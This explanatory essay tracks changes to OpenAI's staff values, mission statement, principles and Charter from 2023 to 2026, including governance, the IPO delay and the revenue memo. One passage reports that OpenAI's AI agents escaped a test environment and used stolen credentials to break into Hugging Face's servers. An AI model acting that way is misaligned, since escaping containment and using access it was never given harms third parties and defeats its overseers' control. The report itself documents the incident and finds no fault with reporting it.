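| Creativity over control (principle) | Prefer creative solutions, "even if sometimes imperfect", to rigidity | None |
| Update quickly (principle) | Start with a hypothesis and change course on new information | None |
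| Intense focus (principle) | Hard work, with "clarity and focus" for making "hard decisions" | Intense and scrappy |

By 2026, OpenAI described AGI more cautiously to applicants. Its 2023 list had promised a "massive positive impact" and mentioned no possible harm. Under the value "Feel the AGI", the company now wrote of "benefits, changes, and risks" that come together. Staff already used the phrase "Feel the AGI", and Leike had included it in his 2024 resignation message.

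"AGI focus" came with a rule that put unrelated work out of scope. "Feel the AGI" describes an attitude, and nothing in the later list excludes any kind of project. OpenAI also dropped "Scale", along with its advice to scale things up when in doubt, and "Team spirit". It probably still wants team spirit, since its interview guide lists collaboration among the qualities it looks for.

OpenAI brought back some of what it had dropped in 2023. "Act with humility" covers feedback and openness to other perspectives, which had been part of "Growth-oriented" and "Thoughtful", and the new references to responsibility and risk restore part of the old concern with consequences. The word "safe" is no longer in the values, but OpenAI used it in the page's main heading, "Develop safe, beneficial AI systems", much as it had in early 2023. Even without the word, the later values have more to do with risk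 than the 2023 ones did.

### When OpenAI replaced the 2023 list

OpenAI had written the later list by July 2025, and no announcement of it has come to light. The evidence for the date comes from another company, Recommend, which was hiring software engineers in Zagreb and had apparently pasted OpenAI's text into a test version of its own careers page. A copy of Recommend's *Shape how productivity and creativity merge with AI* from 18 July 2025 has all four values, the words "Working at OpenAI", and a stray bullet point reading "Test adding new paragraph". It lacks one of the four operating principles, "Intense focus". OpenAI may have added that principle later, or whoever built the test page may have left it out.

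If OpenAI's own page changed at about the same time or earlier, the 2023 list was on it for less than two years. The list may have stayed up elsewhere on the site, because a copy of OpenAI's older jobs page, apparently saved on 11 June 2026, still has "AGI focus" at the top. It is unclear whether applicants could still open that page or whether only the copy remained.

No newer list of values has come to light, but OpenAI has changed how it tests applicants' interest in the mission. *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company began piloting this separate interview in October 2026, starting with candidates for its marketing and human resources teams. An interviewer from another team asks how the candidate would contribute and how they weigh trade-offs. OpenAI told Forlini that there was no "right" answer and that scepticism was welcome.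 In 2023, when OpenAI had a few hundred employees, one complaint was that new hires did not care about AGI. By the time of the pilot, it had about 8,000 employees. The pilot looks like a more direct attempt to deal with that problem than listing "AGI focus" as a value on a web page.

### AGI as one point in a series

OpenAI also changed its mind about what reaching AGI would be like. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an undated OpenAI statement, explained that the company used to expect a "discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected the first AGI to be one in a series of gradually more useful systems.

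The two views imply different kinds of caution. If AGI arrives suddenly, a developer can only practice for that moment, and should treat today's systems as more dangerous than they seem. OpenAI said it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason. If progress is gradual, a developer can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and watching what happens. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment" and concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

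This helps explain why the scope rule disappeared. A company can test whether a project brings it closer to AGI if AGI is a single endpoint, but almost any successful product passes that test when every useful system counts as a step. The Charter's promise to assist a safer rival also becomes harder to apply, because it depends on someone being "close" to building AGI.

The gradual view suits a company that earns its money from releases. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't make it wrong. The argument depends on lessons from one system carrying over to the next. OpenAI itself warned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and accepted that some future models might be too risky for general release. It also acknowledged that people who expected a sudden jump had seen the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety.

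Fidji Simo, who joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its product business, described the company as still judging products by their contribution to AGI. In *Joining OpenAI at 10*, an essay for the company's tenth birthday that December, she called products "steps along the journey to achieving AGI". She wrote that staff often debated whether even a very successful product would distract from the mission, and that the point was "never just to ship something people love". This is close to the 2023 scope rule, which OpenAI had dropped from its list of values months earlier.

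Simo's examples show how loosely such a rule can apply. They include a shopping agent and an app for making AI videos, which grew out of research on teaching AI about physics. She was also an executive writing about her own employer. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, by the following August she was among several senior people who were leaving, and Brockman was running day-to-day operations.

### The mission statement without "safely"

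In its nonprofit tax return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI cut its mission statement to one sentence, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The company removed the word "safely", the aim of deploying "safe AI technology" responsibly, and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change and argued that OpenAI was now putting profits ahead of the safety of its products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*).

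Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the returns year by year and found that OpenAI first used "safely" in the return for 2022. Gioino was therefore wrong to report that every filing before the one for 2024 had included the word. The returns before 2022 had still mentioned "safe" AI, so the return for 2024 was the first with no reference to safety.

Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that it had "rephrased" the mission and planned to achieve it mainly by building "safe AGI", "to serve the same goal". OpenAI may have been referring to an older edit, because the Charter had stated the mission in nearly the same words since 2018. Either way, the tax return now matches what OpenAI had long told the public, so the new sentence is weaker evidence of a sudden change of heart than Ebrahim suggests.

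The deletion could still have consequences. Willison points out that the US tax authority can use a nonprofit's mission statement to judge whether it is keeping to its purpose. Ebrahim worries that a board will be hard to hold accountable for safety if its mission does not mention safety.

However, OpenAI accepted safety conditions when it restructured in October 2025. According to Ebrahim, a committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a product's release, and the for-profit company's directors must consider only the mission, not money, on questions of safety and security. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)).

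Ebrahim also writes that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control because it kept only 26% of the shares. That confuses ownership with control, since by his own account the nonprofit still appoints every director of the for-profit company. His stronger objection is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. In September 2026, OpenAI added Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* noted that only two of the board's 11 members then had no seat on the for-profit's board, and called this the bare minimum required by the agreement with California.

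### Altman's principles and the Charter

On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement listing five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman wrote that either a few companies would control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or people would hold that power "in a decentralized way", and that OpenAI wanted the second. Much of the text is about giving people access to AI, building data centres and sharing the economic gains.

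AGI is much less prominent in Altman's text than in the Charter. Altman used the term twice, once in the mission and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts", while the Charter, which is less than half as long, uses it 12 times. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described AGI as "rhetorically defused" and the company as moving towards a social and political role.

Earlier that month, Altman had written on his personal blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody held the ring. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this as a clue to why he was playing AGI down. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* described the document more sceptically, as a justification of OpenAI's business decisions. Altman gave that reading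 some support by defending "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" as the product of a belief in universal prosperity.

He did not repeat the promise to stop competing with a safer rival and help it. He came closest when he predicted that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This goes beyond the Charter by allowing for a pause even when no rival is ahead. But he stated it as an expectation and gave no trigger of the kind the Charter suggested.

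Desmarais concluded that OpenAI would "no longer step aside", but the company had not said so. Altman never mentioned the Charter, and its promise to step aside was unaltered in a copy of the OpenAI page from 24 June 2026. In July, OpenAI still recommended the Charter to job applicants in its interview guide. Meanwhile, OpenAI (2026) had opened its public policy agenda by saying that Altman's five principles guide its work. OpenAI has therefore neither withdrawn the promise nor reaffirmed it. The promise's legal force is also doubtful, because the agreements that once bound investors and employees to the Charter belonged to the old capped-profit company.

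Under "adaptability", Altman promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI had not met that standard when it rewrote its careers page in 2023, or apparently when it did so again by 2025. Altman could have started to meet it by explaining what the new document meant for the Charter.

OpenAI also published five values for its AI models in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's guidance on how its models should behave, starting with "faithfulness to human intent", and does not affect the list of values for staff.

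### What OpenAI did in 2026

The technology newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. Ebrahim cites this, along with the missing word "safely", as a sign that OpenAI's priorities had changed. The closure alone is weak evidence, because a company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere.

OpenAI's decision to delay its stock market listing is more telling, because a listing would have helped it raise money and the delay potentially gave its competitor Anthropic more room for a listing of its own. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reported that in September the company ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing AI safety concerns. Ebrahim had warned that going public would increase the pressure on OpenAI to make money for shareholders, which the delay postponed.

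OpenAI was under a good deal of pressure to be careful. In July, it had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

In the aftermath, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and in October the two sides gave conflicting accounts of why (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its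 near-term interests. OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers warned that the firings had already made colleagues less willing to speak up.

They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four organisations, including METR, would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

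OpenAI has since made revenue a more explicit priority. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, Brockman told staff in a 3 December memo that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner. He said they should consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and plan six months ahead instead of two years. OpenAI was preparing for an IPO in 2027, and its revenue was nearly 20% below target.

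This is a very different test from the 2023 scope rule. It is also hard to reconcile with Simo's account of a year earlier, in which products were not the goal. Brockman did leave room for long-term work, such as drug development and research on the most advanced reasoning models. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him telling staff to resist any pressures "which get in the way of the mission". Altman had made a similar commitment in October, when OpenAI did not yet have public shareholders. He said that the mission would come before the share price and that if the price dropped, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).
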